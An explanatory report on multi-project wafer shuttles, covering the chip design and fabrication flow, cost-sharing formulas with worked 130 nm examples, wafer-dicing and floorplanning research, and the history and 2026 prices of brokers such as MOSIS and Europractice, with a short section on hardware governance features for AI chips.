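# Multi-project wafer shuttles: how small designers get custom chips made, at what cost and in what numbers

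## How a custom chip is made, and what a shuttle run is

In a multi-project wafer run, or shuttle, several customers' chip designs share one set of masks and the same silicon wafers. Universities, hobbyists and small firms use shuttles to get a few chips of their own design without paying for a whole production run. Large chip companies use them too, mostly to test circuits before ordering in volume. Sharing saves money because most of the expense of a small order comes before the first usable chip and hardly depends on how many chips the customer wants.

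A custom chip of this sort is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), silicon that a factory makes to carry out one particular function. That function can be very general, and even a general-purpose processor is an ASIC, according to the *Glossary* of LibreLane, an open-source chip-design tool. The main alternative is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a ready-made chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure by loading a file. An FPGA costs much less up front than an ASIC but much more per unit, and it does the same job more slowly and on more silicon.

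In much of the chip industry, different companies handle design and manufacturing. *How microchips are made*, a guide from ASML, the Dutch company that builds chip-printing machines, distinguishes firms such as Intel and Samsung, which do both, from foundries such as TSMC, GlobalFoundries and UMC, which manufacture chips that other companies design. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm are "fabless", meaning they design chips but own no factory. A student who designs a chip also needs a foundry to make it, but places a much smaller order.

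### From circuit description to layout

A student who has invented a small processor and wants ten working copies starts by describing the circuit in a hardware description language, most likely Verilog or VHDL. The text looks like a computer program, but it describes circuits that all operate at once rather than instructions that run in order. Designers usually write at the register-transfer level (RTL), stating what values the chip stores and how it computes the next values from the present ones at each tick of its clock. The student can simulate the design for free on an ordinary computer and catch many of her mistakes there.

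A synthesis program then translates the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates are standard cells, small circuits already drawn and characterised for a particular manufacturing process. They come in the process design kit (PDK), the foundry's files of rules, device models and basic cells. Nobody can design for a process without its PDK, so the student has to choose her foundry and process before she can get much further. If she changes either one later, she can keep her RTL but has to redo the netlist and everything after it.

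The next step is placement and routing, in which software gives every cell a position and then draws the metal wires that join the cells. The output is a layout file, usually in GDSII, a format that dates from 1978. The file contains only flat geometric shapes and labels, organized by layer. For digital circuits, the software does most of the drawing. Kahng and Spyrou's *The OpenROAD Project* describes an open-source tool that aims to turn a hardware description into a manufacturable layout in 24 hours without human involvement. But in the design flow taught in UNIC-CASS's *Introduction to the Digital Design Flow*, designers change a design that fails at any stage and run it through the tools again.

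When a design fails, it is often at the final checks. The design-rule check is an automated test that the layout respects the limits of the manufacturing process, with no wire too thin to print reliably and no gap so narrow that two wires might merge. A second program compares the layout with the intended circuit, since the tools can produce a printable chip whose power rails are unconnected. Timing analysis checks whether signals reach their destinations before the next clock tick. The design-rule check matters most to the foundry, but it covers only geometry, so a layout can pass it and still produce a chip that computes the wrong results.

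Tapeout is the handover of the finished layout to the manufacturer. The name dates from when designers delivered their files on magnetic tape; now they upload them. Mistakes found after tapeout are expensive because fixing them generally requires at least some new masks and another wait of several months.

### From masks to packaged chips

A mask, or reticle, is a plate that carries the pattern for a layer of the chip, and a mask set is all the plates for a chip, with one or more per layer. ASML's *Lithography principles* compares the printing machine to a projector. Light passes through the mask, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, repeating this until the wafer is full. The area that one exposure covers is called the reticle field.

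A small design takes up only a fraction of that field. The rest can hold more copies of the same design or other people's designs. Shuttles are possible because the machine prints the field the same way in either case.

Li describes how the factory builds each layer in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. The factory deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer and coats it with resist, a light-sensitive layer. In the more common kind of resist, light makes the exposed areas soluble, so they wash away and leave openings in the shape of the pattern. Gases or chemical baths then etch the material under the openings. At some layers the factory also fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which is how it creates transistors. It then strips off the remaining resist and begins the next layer.

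The most modern chips have up to 100 layers. Older processes need far fewer, but still enough to make manufacturing slow. ASML's guides differ on whether it takes hundreds or thousands of steps, presumably because of different counting methods, but they roughly agree that it takes three to four months. Slides from Cal Poly RAMP, a university chip-design group, give students an estimate of three to six months from tapeout to receiving their chips.

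A diamond saw cuts the finished wafer into dies, which are individual chips before packaging. A wafer can yield a few dozen large dies or thousands of small ones. A bare die is fragile, and its contacts are too small for ordinary soldering, so an assembly firm packages it by mounting it on a base, connecting its contact pads to larger external terminals, often with very fine wires, and sealing everything together.

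Then someone has to test the chip. In volume production, the manufacturer tests dies electrically and discards the bad ones. Shuttle customers typically receive untested dies, and their only evidence that the process ran within limits is the foundry's measurements of its own test structures. So the student must power up her processor, feed it signals and find the cause of any faults, a stage engineers call bring-up. The Cal Poly RAMP slides warn that bring-up often takes a huge share of the budget and that only some of the chips will work.

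### Why a private run is out of reach, and what a shuttle does about it

Chip makers separate the cost of each additional chip from non-recurring cost, the money that a customer spends once per design, however many chips come out. Design work and software belong here, and so do the masks. According to AnySilicon, a trade site, the mask set is often the largest non-recurring item in producing an ASIC. If *F* is the total non-recurring cost and *c* the cost of making one more chip, each of *n* chips costs

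*F*/*n* + *c*.

*F* is divided among all the chips in an order, so it adds very little to the cost of each chip when a customer orders a million. If the customer orders only ten, each chip's share is a tenth of *F*, which is 100,000 times as much.

This formula understates the problem for small orders, because foundries process wafers in batches, or lots, and expect a customer to take a minimum quantity. Even one wafer may hold thousands of copies of a small processor, and the student who needs ten would have to pay for all of them. Up to the number of dies in that minimum lot, the number of chips a customer wants has almost no effect on the bill, apart from packaging and testing. Commercial customers face this problem too. TSMC (1998), the largest foundry, called mask and sample costs "a major financial barrier" for them, and TSMC (2000) advertised the shuttle as a way to try a new process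 without committing to large numbers of wafers.

A shuttle splits the cost of masks and wafers among several customers. The foundry, or a broker (an organisation that collects small customers' designs and books shared runs at foundries), places many designs side by side in one reticle field, orders a single mask set for all of them, and sends each customer the dies with their design. Each customer pays a share, commonly in proportion to area. TSMC's original scheme divided the chip area into blocks and charged by the block; other services sell each customer a slot of fixed area. In return, customers must finish by the shuttle's closing date, fit the area on offer and accept the modest number of dies that a shared wafer yields. They can still use recent technology, at least in principle, since TSMC's *CyberShuttle* page lists shared runs on processes from 0.5 μm (500 nm) down to 2 nm.

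### What node names mean, and why old lines still run

A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The length used to correspond to something on the chip, such as the smallest feature the process could print, but according to LibreLane it has been "more or less arbitrary" since the mid-1990s. On a 28 nm chip, neither the transistor gates nor the spacing of the wires measures 28 nm, and the 130 nm process of the American foundry SkyWater is a hybrid of 180 nm and 130 nm technology. A smaller number still means more transistors per square millimetre and, as a rule, more computation for the same electrical power.

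The chip industry calls older processes mature or legacy. There is no universal cut-off, but here the terms cover 28 nm and everything older. The 180 nm generation reached production around 1999 and 130 nm around 2001. Such processes now bring in a small share of the market leader's revenue. TSMC (2026) reported that 7 nm and newer processes made up 77% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter, leaving 23% for all older processes. Revenue is a poor measure of how many chips the world needs from these older processes, however, because a wafer made on an advanced process sells for far more.

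They make mostly unglamorous parts. Tom's Hardware's *Government Survey*, an article on a US Commerce Department inquiry into chip shortages, lists microcontrollers (the small computers inside appliances and cars) at 180 nm and other nodes, analog chips at 130 and 180 nm, and optoelectronic parts for sensors and switches at 180 nm. Analog chips handle continuously varying voltages, as in image sensors and power supplies. Many such circuits gain little from smaller transistors, and some would work worse, because a transistor that switches a high voltage has to be large enough to withstand it. An official at BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, described legacy chips as "essential components in almost every part of our critical infrastructure".

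Demand for these parts is currently strong. Most 180 nm and 130 nm lines process 8-inch (200 mm) wafers, while newer factories use 300 mm wafers, so figures for 8-inch production are a fair but imperfect guide to these older lines. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) puts the average utilisation of 8-inch lines at the ten largest foundries at nearly 90% in 2026, up from around 80% in 2025. The growth comes largely from power-management chips, many of them for AI servers. Meanwhile, in *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts Fuels Potential 8-Inch* (2026), TrendForce projected a 2.4% fall in world 8-inch capacity for the year, as TSMC and Samsung reduce theirs.

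A foundry cannot leave an old process quickly, because customers with products already on sale need time to retire them or qualify another manufacturer. TrendForce therefore expects TSMC to take one to three years to withdraw its mature capacity. A student's 130 nm processor is made on a production line that keeps running because of orders from makers of power supplies and car parts.

### Chips with and without governance features

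A governance feature is a function within a chip that lets an authority verify or limit the chip's use. The proposals mostly concern the powerful processors that data centres use for AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several. In one, a chip proves roughly where it is by answering coded challenges from servers at known locations. Each server converts the delay in the reply into a distance, and the distances together narrow down the chip's position. In another, the chip runs only with a licence, a cryptographic key that expires after a set amount of computation, so the owner has to keep applying to a regulator for new ones. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sketches the hardware for a similar arrangement, in which a tamper-resistant security module blocks the chip from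 operating unless its software and any required licence are up to date. A third idea is to cap the number of chips that can link together, which would make it harder to assemble a large training cluster without permission.

Some of these functions could run as software on existing chips, but they all ultimately rely on circuits that are hard to remove or bypass. Those circuits are part of the chip's layout, and whoever commissions the layout decides what goes into it. The design-rule check detects faults such as a wire that is too thin, but not a missing licence lock. The manufacturing steps themselves therefore don't prevent someone with an original design and a place on a shuttle from getting a chip without governance features. How much that is worth is still an open question, which depends on how many such chips the person could get, at which nodes and at what cost, and how much computing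 the chips could do.

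## How sharing masks and wafers divides the cost

On a shuttle, each customer's bill comes to roughly

*s* × (*M* + *W* × *p*) + *h*.

Here *s* is the customer's share of the reticle area, *M* the price of the mask set, *W* the number of wafers in the run and *p* the price of one processed wafer. The last term, *h*, is the handling cost, which covers checking the layout, cutting, packaging, shipping and the broker's margin. Sharing does little to reduce *h*, because each design must be checked and shipped separately.

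Cost models define a design's share, *s*, differently. *CATCH* (2025), a model for systems built from several small dies, uses the fraction of the reticle that the design occupies. If a fifth of the reticle is empty, the shares add up to only 80% and the operator has to cover the remaining cost. *Design Space Exploration for Minimizing Multi-Project Wafer Production Cost*, by Lin, Wu and colleagues, instead divides the design's area by the total area of the participating designs, so the customers also pay for the empty space.

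Charging everything by area is also a simplification. Each exposure prints one copy of every design in the field, large or small, so Lin and colleagues split the cost of exposures by the number of dies each customer wants. They split the mask cost by area, and the rest of the wafer cost by area multiplied by the number of dies. If everyone buys the same size of slot and wants the same number of dies, all these rules give the same split and the simple formula is exact.

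Suppose *N* customers buy equal slots, fill the field and want *V* dies each. If a wafer holds *D* dies of that size, each customer gets *D*/*N* of them, so the run needs *VN*/*D* wafers. With *s* = 1/*N*, the bill becomes

*M*/*N* + *Vp*/*D* + *h*.

The number of customers no longer appears in the second term. A new customer lowers everyone's mask bill, but the run then needs more wafers, and each customer still pays for the silicon they receive. Sharing therefore saves money mainly on masks, though it also spares small customers from having to buy the foundry's minimum lot.

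### Forty customers, a thousand dies each

*Budget silicon manufacturing*, wafer.space's sales page for 180 nm runs, lists a 3.93 × 5.12 mm slot (about 20 mm²) with 1,000 dies for $7,000 to $8,000. Forty of these slots, arranged eight by five, would measure about 31.4 × 25.6 mm and just fit within 33 × 26 mm, the largest field that common lithography scanners print.

A standard estimate of the number of dies on a wafer of diameter *d* is

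π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*),

where *A* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies lost at the round edge. A 200 mm wafer holds 1,561 − 99, or about 1,460 dies, which is 37 per slot. Twenty-seven wafers would leave each customer about a dozen dies short of 1,000, so the run needs 28. A 300 mm wafer holds about 3,360 dies, or 84 per slot, and 12 wafers are enough.

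The figure of 37 copies is somewhat optimistic because it counts every whole die, including those in fields that run off the edge of the wafer. Only about 23 complete fields of this size fit on a 200 mm wafer, so more than a third of the copies come from partial fields. *The New Small Wheel electronics* (2023) describes a shared 130 nm wafer that carries chips for a particle detector at CERN. That wafer has 86 fields but yields only 62 to 66 copies of each detector chip that appears once per field. Its fields are also smaller, about 20.8 mm square, and each would hold only 20 of the slots assumed here, so forty customers would need two mask sets.

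Foundries seldom publish what they charge for masks and wafers, so the prices here are old. Tech Design Forums' *Share and share alike*, written when 32 nm was still a forecast, puts a 130 nm mask set at $500,000 to $600,000. For wafers, Lin and colleagues assume $2,500 plus exposures for a 300 mm wafer at 90 nm. A smaller wafer on an older process should cost less, so $2,500 is probably enough with exposures included. Taking $550,000 for the masks and leaving out handling gives these results for 200 mm wafers:

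| Slots sold | Dies per customer | Wafers | Masks and wafers | Cost per slot | Cost per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 3 | $557,500 | $13,900 | $139 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 28 | $620,000 | $15,500 | $15.50 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 274 | $1,235,000 | $30,900 | $3.09 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 28 | $620,000 | $31,000 | $31 |

When 40 customers order 1,000 dies each, masks make up 89% of the bill. If they all ordered 100 instead, each would save only 10%.

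A newer process costs more, mainly because of the masks. Lin and colleagues put the cost of a 90 nm mask set at $1.24 million for a 25 × 25 mm field, which is smaller than the field in this example. They also estimate that printing all 28 layers costs $38 per field position, so a 300 mm wafer with about 90 positions costs about $5,900. Twelve wafers add $71,000, bringing the cost of a slot to about $33,000.

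Even the 130 nm estimate is about twice what wafer.space charges. At its prices, 40 full slots would bring in $280,000 to $320,000, which would also have to cover handling. The most likely explanation is that 180 nm masks are cheaper and that mask prices have fallen since the 2000s. Jeong, Kahng and Progler (2011), in *Cost-driven mask strategies considering parametric yield, defectivity, and production volume*, assumed that prices drop by 20% a year after a node's introduction, though they couldn't keep falling at that rate forever.

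### When half the slots stay empty

If only 20 of the 40 slots sell, the masks cost the same. Each design still yields 37 dies per wafer, so the run still needs 28 wafers. The $620,000 is then split among 20 customers, and the cost per slot doubles to $31,000. If the operator has already promised slots at $15,500, it loses $310,000 instead.

The operator could fill the gaps with second copies of the designs it has sold. Each wafer would then hold twice as many chips of those designs, which would halve the number of wafers to 14. But this would save only $35,000, so a slot would still cost about $29,000.

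Ordering a smaller field helps much more. In Lin and colleagues' 90 nm figures, a 16 × 24 mm field has 61% of the area of the 25 × 25 mm field and costs 59% as much, or $728,000. If 130 nm masks also cost 59% as much on a smaller field, the half-sold run would cost about $18,000 per slot. But the operator has to know about the shortfall before it orders the masks, which is a good reason to set a minimum fill, as ChipFoundry does, or to close sales before the designs are due.

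### Why cutting the wafer wastes chips

The saws that cut most wafers can only make straight cuts from one side to the other. When the dies are the same size and sit in a regular grid, every cut runs between rows or columns without damaging any dies. When the designs differ in size, a cut along the edge of one may go through its neighbour. Lin and colleagues give an example with ten designs in a field, where the cuts that free one design destroy two others and leave a fourth unusable.

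Kahng, Măndoiu and colleagues (2004) treated wafer dicing as a graph problem in *Multi-Project Reticle Floorplanning and Wafer Dicing*. They draw a point for each design and join two points if no set of straight vertical cuts can cut out both designs intact. A second graph does the same for horizontal cuts. Any group of designs with no joined pair can be cut out together. The algorithm assigns one such group to each row and each column of fields on the wafer, so different parts of the wafer lose different designs.

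The number of these conflicts depends on the reticle floorplan, which sets where each design sits in the field. Kahng and colleagues compared several floorplanning methods on ten invented sets of 9 to 20 designs, assuming a wafer with 100 fields and so 100 copies of each design. Packing the designs as tightly as possible left an average of only about 10 intact copies of the scarcest design. Lining up the edges and leaving small gaps raised this to 19 but took 6% more area. The best method was simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the floorplan and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. It left 24 intact copies.

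In a follow-up, *Yield-Driven Multi-Project Reticle Design and Wafer Dicing*, Kahng, Mandoiu and colleagues used real orders from six runs by the French broker CMP, each with 12 to 31 designs and between 6 and 67 copies of each design. The older method cut every wafer the same way and needed 38 wafers in total. The new method gives each wafer its own cutting plan, so designs destroyed when cutting one wafer can be kept intact on another. It needed 22 wafers, 42% fewer, or 14 if the operator first cut each wafer into quarters. These savings require no changes to the masks.

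Their new floorplans look less convincing. They required 20 wafers in total, down from 22 with the floorplans CMP's engineer had drawn by hand, but took up about 22% more reticle area. Masks dominate the cost of a small run, so using larger masks to save two wafers may well be a bad trade.

Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising the total cost. Their program generates dozens of floorplans, simulates the cutting of each, adds up the cost of masks, exposures and wafers, and keeps the cheapest. They tried it on two industrial sets of 10 and 13 designs, with 60 to 300 dies of each design. The best floorplan cost 47% less than the worst for one set and 30% less for the other. Compared with the average floorplan, the savings were 34% and 17%, according to their presentation slides. The average is a more realistic baseline, since nobody would deliberately choose the worst floorplan.

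Plasma dicing would remove much of the difficulty. It etches the lines between dies instead of sawing them, which lets designers place dies more freely, according to *CATCH*. An operator can also avoid the problem by selling slots of one size, which is why it did not arise in the 40-slot example. Half-size slots bring some of it back, because a saw cut between two halves would also split any full slot in the same row or column.

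### Sharing a die or a plate

The usual way to share is to place different designs side by side in the field. An older arrangement, the multi-project chip, combines several designs into one die and repeats that die across the wafer. Because all the dies are identical, they can be sawn apart without cutting through any of them. But every customer receives everyone's designs, and somebody has to combine them into a working chip.

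This arrangement also avoids the minimum purchase, which can be far larger than a research circuit. *Chipstitch* (Kim, Yarzada and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smallest block on Intel's 16 nm shuttle is 4 mm² and costs $80,000. The paper also mentions a cryptographic circuit that needed only 0.076 mm² of a 12 nm process, less than a tenth of the smallest area sold at such nodes.

Kim and colleagues' system packs circuits of several shapes onto a grid within one die and runs the shared wiring through the gaps. It turns off the power to every circuit except the one under test, so a designer can measure that circuit's power use. For a set of 25 circuits, they calculate that this costs 9.9 to 14.5 times less than buying ordinary shuttle places, and they project an entry price of $200 at 16 nm. They based the calculation on finished layouts and have not yet shown the system working in silicon.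 Tiny Tapeout, a service aimed at beginners, already sells small pieces of a shared die on older processes.

Multi-layer masks save money by putting several layers of a chip on one plate. In *Prototyping & Fabrication Services*, Europractice, a European broker for universities and companies, describes a plate with one layer in each of its four quadrants. A process with 28 layers then needs seven plates instead of 28. When the machine prints one layer, it blocks the other three quadrants, so each exposure covers a quarter of the usual area and each layer takes about four times as many exposures.

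That exchange makes sense only for small orders. Jeong and colleagues modelled a similar exchange between large and small fields for an 8 × 8 mm chip at 45 nm. A field with two copies of the chip was cheapest for orders of up to about 20 wafers. The cheapest field size then grew with the order, reaching a full field of nine copies at around 100 wafers. When they assumed that exposures cost more than five times as much, the full field became cheapest at about ten wafers.

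The number of plates falls by a factor of four, but the price falls by less. Open-Silicon (2007), a chip-design company, advertised savings of up to 50% on masks for 90 nm and smaller processes. One reason may be that plates vary widely in price. In Jeong and colleagues' 90 nm figures, a full-size plate costs $112,000 for the most demanding layers and $10,000 for the least demanding, so eliminating the cheap plates saves little.

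A customer can use multi-layer masks without partners, and so without waiting for them. In *Flexible prototyping solutions to make your ideas come alive in silicon*, the foundry X-FAB lists flexible dates as an advantage of these masks over shuttles. Europractice uses both techniques to reduce costs.

### Few dies and fixed dates

Shuttles usually deliver few copies of each design because every wafer carries all the customers' designs. Suppose 39 customers in the 130 nm example want 100 dies each, and the fortieth wants 10,000. Three wafers are enough for the 39, but the last customer needs 274. The extra 271 wafers cost $677,500, and nearly all of their silicon goes into dies that nobody ordered. A private mask set would cost that customer less. Tsai, Lin and Wu (2007), in *Reticle Design for Minimizing Multiproject Wafer Production Cost*, put the point at which shuttles stop being economical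 at a few thousand to tens of thousands of dies.

Many customers get far fewer than that. *Foundry Services*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, lists minimum orders of 25 or 50 samples. X-FAB gives its shuttle customers only a small number of samples and does not allow volume production with the shared masks. An operator can give everyone 1,000 dies cheaply if all the customers want about the same number. In the example, going from 100 to 1,000 dies adds only about $1,600 to each bill.

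Sharing also ties customers to fixed dates. The operator cannot finish the masks until it has the last design, so it sets a deadline, and customers who finish early must wait. For example, wafer.space wants designs for its third run by 16 December 2026 and plans to ship the parts in the second quarter of 2027. A customer who finds a serious error after the deadline must either accept a faulty chip or wait for the next run.

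The follow-up by Kahng and colleagues estimates the cost of waiting. It assumes that a mask set costs $500,000, that each week of delay costs a project $150,000, and that projects become ready at random over ten weeks. Packing as many designs as possible onto each mask set then cost 32% more than giving every project its own masks. Grouping projects that finished at about the same time cost 64% less. These results depend heavily on the assumed cost of delay, at which waiting three and a half weeks costs more than a mask set. That assumption may be realistic for a company about to launch a product, but delay costs a student much less, so the shuttle still saves her money.

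### Does sharing cut the price to 5–10%?

Europractice's *MPW Fabrication* claims that sharing reduces the cost of a full prototype run "to 10% or even 5% of the initial price". The formula gives those percentages when 10 or 20 customers share a full run equally. The CMP runs had 12 to 31 designs, with average shares between 8% and 3%, so the claim fits at least one broker's runs. In the 130 nm example, a slot costs just under 3% of what a private customer would pay for a mask set and one wafer, or just under 6% if half the slots are empty.

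Recent shuttle prices allow a rougher test of the claim, because the available mask prices are much older. Kim and colleagues list TSMC's 180 nm process at $1,250 per mm² through the broker Muse, with a minimum of 5 mm². A 20 mm² design would cost $25,000, which is 4–5% of the old price of a 130 nm mask set and presumably a larger fraction of a 180 nm set. At 28 nm they list $13,800 per mm². The nearest available mask price is $3 million, the highest forecast that Tech Design Forums reported for 32 nm. A 1 mm² design would cost about 0.5% of that, a 20 mm² design 9% and a 100 mm² design 46%. So the claim is about right for a medium-sized design, but it understates the saving for a tiny one and greatly overstates it for a large one.

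The comparison also depends on what the customer would otherwise have bought. A customer buying its own mask set for a 20 mm² chip wouldn't need a full-size field. Lin and colleagues put a 90 nm mask set with an 8 × 8 mm field at $296,000, less than a quarter of the price of the 25 × 25 mm set. The $33,000 slot costs under 3% of the large set but 11% of the small one. Printing such small fields makes each wafer more expensive, but that may not matter to someone who needs only one or two.

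Europractice's percentage covers only manufacturing, and an ordinary shuttle does not reduce the cost of engineering work. Kim and colleagues name engineers' pay and fabrication as the main costs of a chip project, which they estimate takes a full team six months to a few years.

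## Access through MOSIS, Europractice and other brokers

Students usually buy a place on a shuttle from a broker. The broker books the run and also provides technical help. Small customers often need a lot of this help for a very small order, according to Europractice (2024).

### What a broker does

The broker's first task is to get the customer a PDK. Most foundries keep their PDKs confidential, so the customer has to sign a non-disclosure agreement first, sometimes with several parties. NW-AI Hub (2026), an American research programme for AI hardware, requires a four-way agreement between the designer, the hub, the broker and TSMC for a TSMC 28 nm shuttle planned for November 2026.

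Guthaus, Batten and colleagues (2023) found in *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* that American universities often refuse to sign these agreements because of the terms on ownership of inventions, liability and export control. Some foundries make users wait out a one-year "cooldown period" before moving to a competitor's comparable process. Many release the PDK only to customers who have committed to a tapeout, so a team has to choose a process before it can try designing for one. A PDK for 28 nm or below can exceed a terabyte and take specialists several days to install.

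Under its *Terms and Conditions*, Europractice accepts a design only after receiving a signed registration form and checking the layout for errors. Passing these checks does not guarantee that the chip will work. Europractice guarantees only that the wafers have passed the foundry's standard tests. If its packaging goes wrong, the customer must supply replacement dies or, if there are no spares, pay for another run.

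The broker then merges the accepted layouts, sends them to the foundry and ships the finished dies to their owners. The duty of confidentiality lasts five years and covers yield data (the share of chips that work), even when customers measured the yield themselves.

### MOSIS, from student projects to defence electronics

The oldest of these services grew out of university teaching. In 1978, Lynn Conway taught a chip-design course at MIT that led to the multi-project chip, and around the same time she and Carver Mead wrote the textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems*. According to Guthaus and colleagues, the book turned digital chip design from a hard physics problem into a much easier computer science problem. Soon, far more people could design a chip than could afford to have one made.

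Danny Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, set up the Metal Oxide Semiconductor Implementation Service (MOSIS) to close that gap. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded it. A trial run in August 1980 put 65 projects from eight organisations on 18 dies. Regular service began in January 1981, and designers got their chips back about a month after a run closed. MOSIS handled more than 12,000 projects in the 1980s, including early versions of the MIPS and SPARC processors.

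MOSIS started with government money but was self-sustaining by 1987, according to CA DREAMS's *MOSIS 2.0*, and went on to serve more than 100 companies, 50 US government laboratories and agencies, and over 800 colleges and universities. The National Science Foundation initially helped pay for free chips for university classes, and profits from commercial customers later covered the cost. Guthaus and colleagues call making and testing a chip through MOSIS "a rite of passage" for thousands of engineering students.

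MOSIS ended the free programme in 2020 and also dropped the 0.6 μm process that classes had used. At the time, enrolment in chip-design courses was falling at most universities, and many were considering giving up their software licences. Guthaus and colleagues wanted a new national centre to restart free student runs. They thought an old process such as 180 nm would usually be good enough for these.

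MOSIS continued its paid service and, in November 2022, agreed to sell shuttle places on SkyWater's 130 nm and 90 nm processes. By then it had processed over 60,000 designs at more than a dozen foundries, according to *The MOSIS Service of ISI and SkyWater Collaborate* (Gruet, 2022).

A year later the university reorganised it as MOSIS 2.0, and defence funding resumed. All About Circuits describes the new service as a core part of CA DREAMS, one of eight regional hubs in the Defense Department's Microelectronics Commons programme. The service links seven university laboratories, three defence manufacturers' factories and seven commercial foundries. It began accepting outside customers in the summer of 2024 and opened an online storefront that October.

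The new service, MOSIS 2.0, focuses much more on compound semiconductors such as gallium nitride, which suit high-frequency radio and radar. It describes its target uses as advanced radio, 5G and 6G networks and electronic warfare, and the next run listed on its front page, on 15 December 2026, uses gallium nitride. Some university designers can still get free chips, but on narrower terms. Northrop Grumman, a defence company, is offering to make the winning entries in a design contest at its own expense, using a radio-switch technology and a radiation-hardened 0.8 μm process.

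MOSIS 2.0 also sells places on ordinary silicon runs. Its *Offered MPW Services* lists TSMC processes from 350 nm to 12 nm, Samsung processes from 130 nm to 28 nm, SkyWater processes at 130 nm and 90 nm, and a wide range from GlobalFoundries. Most processes have at least two runs a year. The catalogue contains no prices, so customers have to ask for a quotation.

The GlobalFoundries agreement, which dates from July 2026, covers both shared runs and private mask sets for production. Design & Reuse's *MOSIS 2.0 and GlobalFoundries Partnership* presents it as a move from mainly academic customers towards commercial ones. MOSIS 2.0 is still small compared with the original MOSIS, which handled 1,880 projects in 1989. The new service has reported contact with 200 to 300 customers and expected 50 to 100 tapeouts over the year.

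### Who runs Europractice and who can use it

Europractice now handles far more designs than MOSIS. Its customers submitted 813 designs in 2023, over 10% more than the year before. TSMC made most of them, followed by the German research institute IHP and then GlobalFoundries.

The European Commission helped launch Europractice in 1995 to replace an earlier scheme called Eurochip. Five partners run it: imec in Belgium (the coordinator), Fraunhofer IIS in Germany, Tyndall National Institute in Ireland, Grenoble INP in France and the British research body UKRI-STFC. According to Europractice (2026), it supports more than 600 universities and research institutes each year and offers more than 90 manufacturing technologies. Its current funding comes from the Chips Joint Undertaking, the EU's semiconductor partnership, and runs until September 2028.

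The funding also supports access to professional chip-design software. This can cost more than a university can justify for one course, so Europractice negotiates cheaper licences for teaching and non-commercial research. Over 65,000 licences are available, according to AENEAS's *Chips JU publishes its 2025 Annual Activity Report* (2026). University spinouts can use some of the same tools to build a first chip, but must pay a further fee to sell it.

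Europractice has a discounted and a standard price for most processes. Europractice's *2025 Run Schedules and Prices* sets three conditions for the discount:

- The customer is an academic institution or research facility in one of the 27 EU countries or 17 others, including the UK, Switzerland, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine.
- It is a Europractice member and has paid the full annual fee for chip design.
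- The design is for education or publicly funded research.

Everyone else pays the standard price, but some processes are not open to all of them. Europractice's *Multi-Project-Wafer Prototyping* (2026) lists TSMC runs for academia, research institutes and their spinouts. GlobalFoundries restricts its small-area runs to universities and research institutes. IHP's listed prices apply to companies only if they are designing for education or publicly funded research. A company with a commercial product therefore has fewer options, although imec also serves such companies through a separate business, IC-Link.

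### What a place costs in 2026

In 2003, Europractice introduced "mini@sic" runs for small designs. Several times a year, it buys a standard block from the foundry and resells it in smaller pieces. At UMC's 180 nm process, for example, a 5 × 5 mm block has a standard price of €16,750. Europractice divides it into nine squares with sides of about 1.5 mm and charges €4,110 for each. All nine would cost €36,990, more than twice the price of the whole block, but a student who needs only one saves over €12,000. The higher rate presumably covers the extra handling and the risk that some squares won't sell.

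Europractice's 2026 schedule runs from 0.35 μm processes at ams OSRAM and X-FAB to TSMC's 7 nm process. This table gives the standard price per mm² for some of the silicon processes in between. Where the price list has only a price per block or for a minimum area, the table shows that price divided by the area.

| Process | Price per mm² | Minimum area | Smallest bill, standard | Smallest bill, discounted | Dies delivered |
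|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm, GlobalFoundries | €913 | 6 mm² | €5,478 | €4,980 | not stated |
| 180 nm, X-FAB (XH018, four metal layers) | €1,126 | 10 mm² | €11,260 | €10,800 | 50 |
| 180 nm, UMC | €670 | 25 mm² | €16,750 | €15,920 | not stated |
| 130 nm, IHP (SG13CMOS) | €4,500 | 0.8 mm² | €3,600 | €2,880 | 40 |
| 130 nm, GlobalFoundries (BCDlite) | €1,760 | 12 mm² | €21,120 | €19,200 | not stated |
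| 65 nm, TSMC mini@sic | €4,491 | 1 mm² | €4,491 | €3,691 | not stated |
| 65 nm, UMC | €2,734 | 16 mm² | €43,750 | €41,580 | not stated |
| 28 nm, TSMC mini@sic | €10,609 | 1 mm² | €10,609 | €8,509 | not stated |
| 28 nm, GlobalFoundries | €12,430 | 4 mm² | €49,720 | €45,200 | not stated |
| 16 nm, TSMC mini@sic | €30,592 | 1 mm² | €30,592 | €26,592 | not stated |
| 12 nm, GlobalFoundries | €27,500 | 4 mm² | €110,000 | €100,000 | not stated |

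Prices for TSMC's ordinary shuttle blocks are missing because Europractice provides them only through a request form. UMC's 28 nm price is also available only on request.

For a small design, the minimum area matters more than the price per mm². IHP charges over two and a half times as much per mm² as GlobalFoundries does at 130 nm, but its minimum charge is about a sixth as large. IHP is therefore cheaper for designs under about 4.7 mm², although the two processes suit different circuits. Mini@sic runs similarly lower the minimum charge at finer nodes. Guthaus and colleagues reported that some services required at least 2 × 2 mm at 16 nm and below, which cost close to $100,000. The GlobalFoundries 12 nm process still costs roughly that much, but a university can now get 1 mm² of TSMC's 16 nm process for less than a third as much.

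Large designs get no such relief. At the listed rate, a 100 mm² chip on the GlobalFoundries 12 nm process would cost €2.75 million for a prototype quantity of dies.

The discount is modest, ranging in the table from 4% at X-FAB to 20% at IHP and on TSMC's 28 nm process. IHP also has an intermediate rate for academics outside the EU, who pay €3,825 per mm² for the process in the table, compared with €3,600 for academics in the EU. An American university pays more than a German one, but the difference alone would rarely stop a project.

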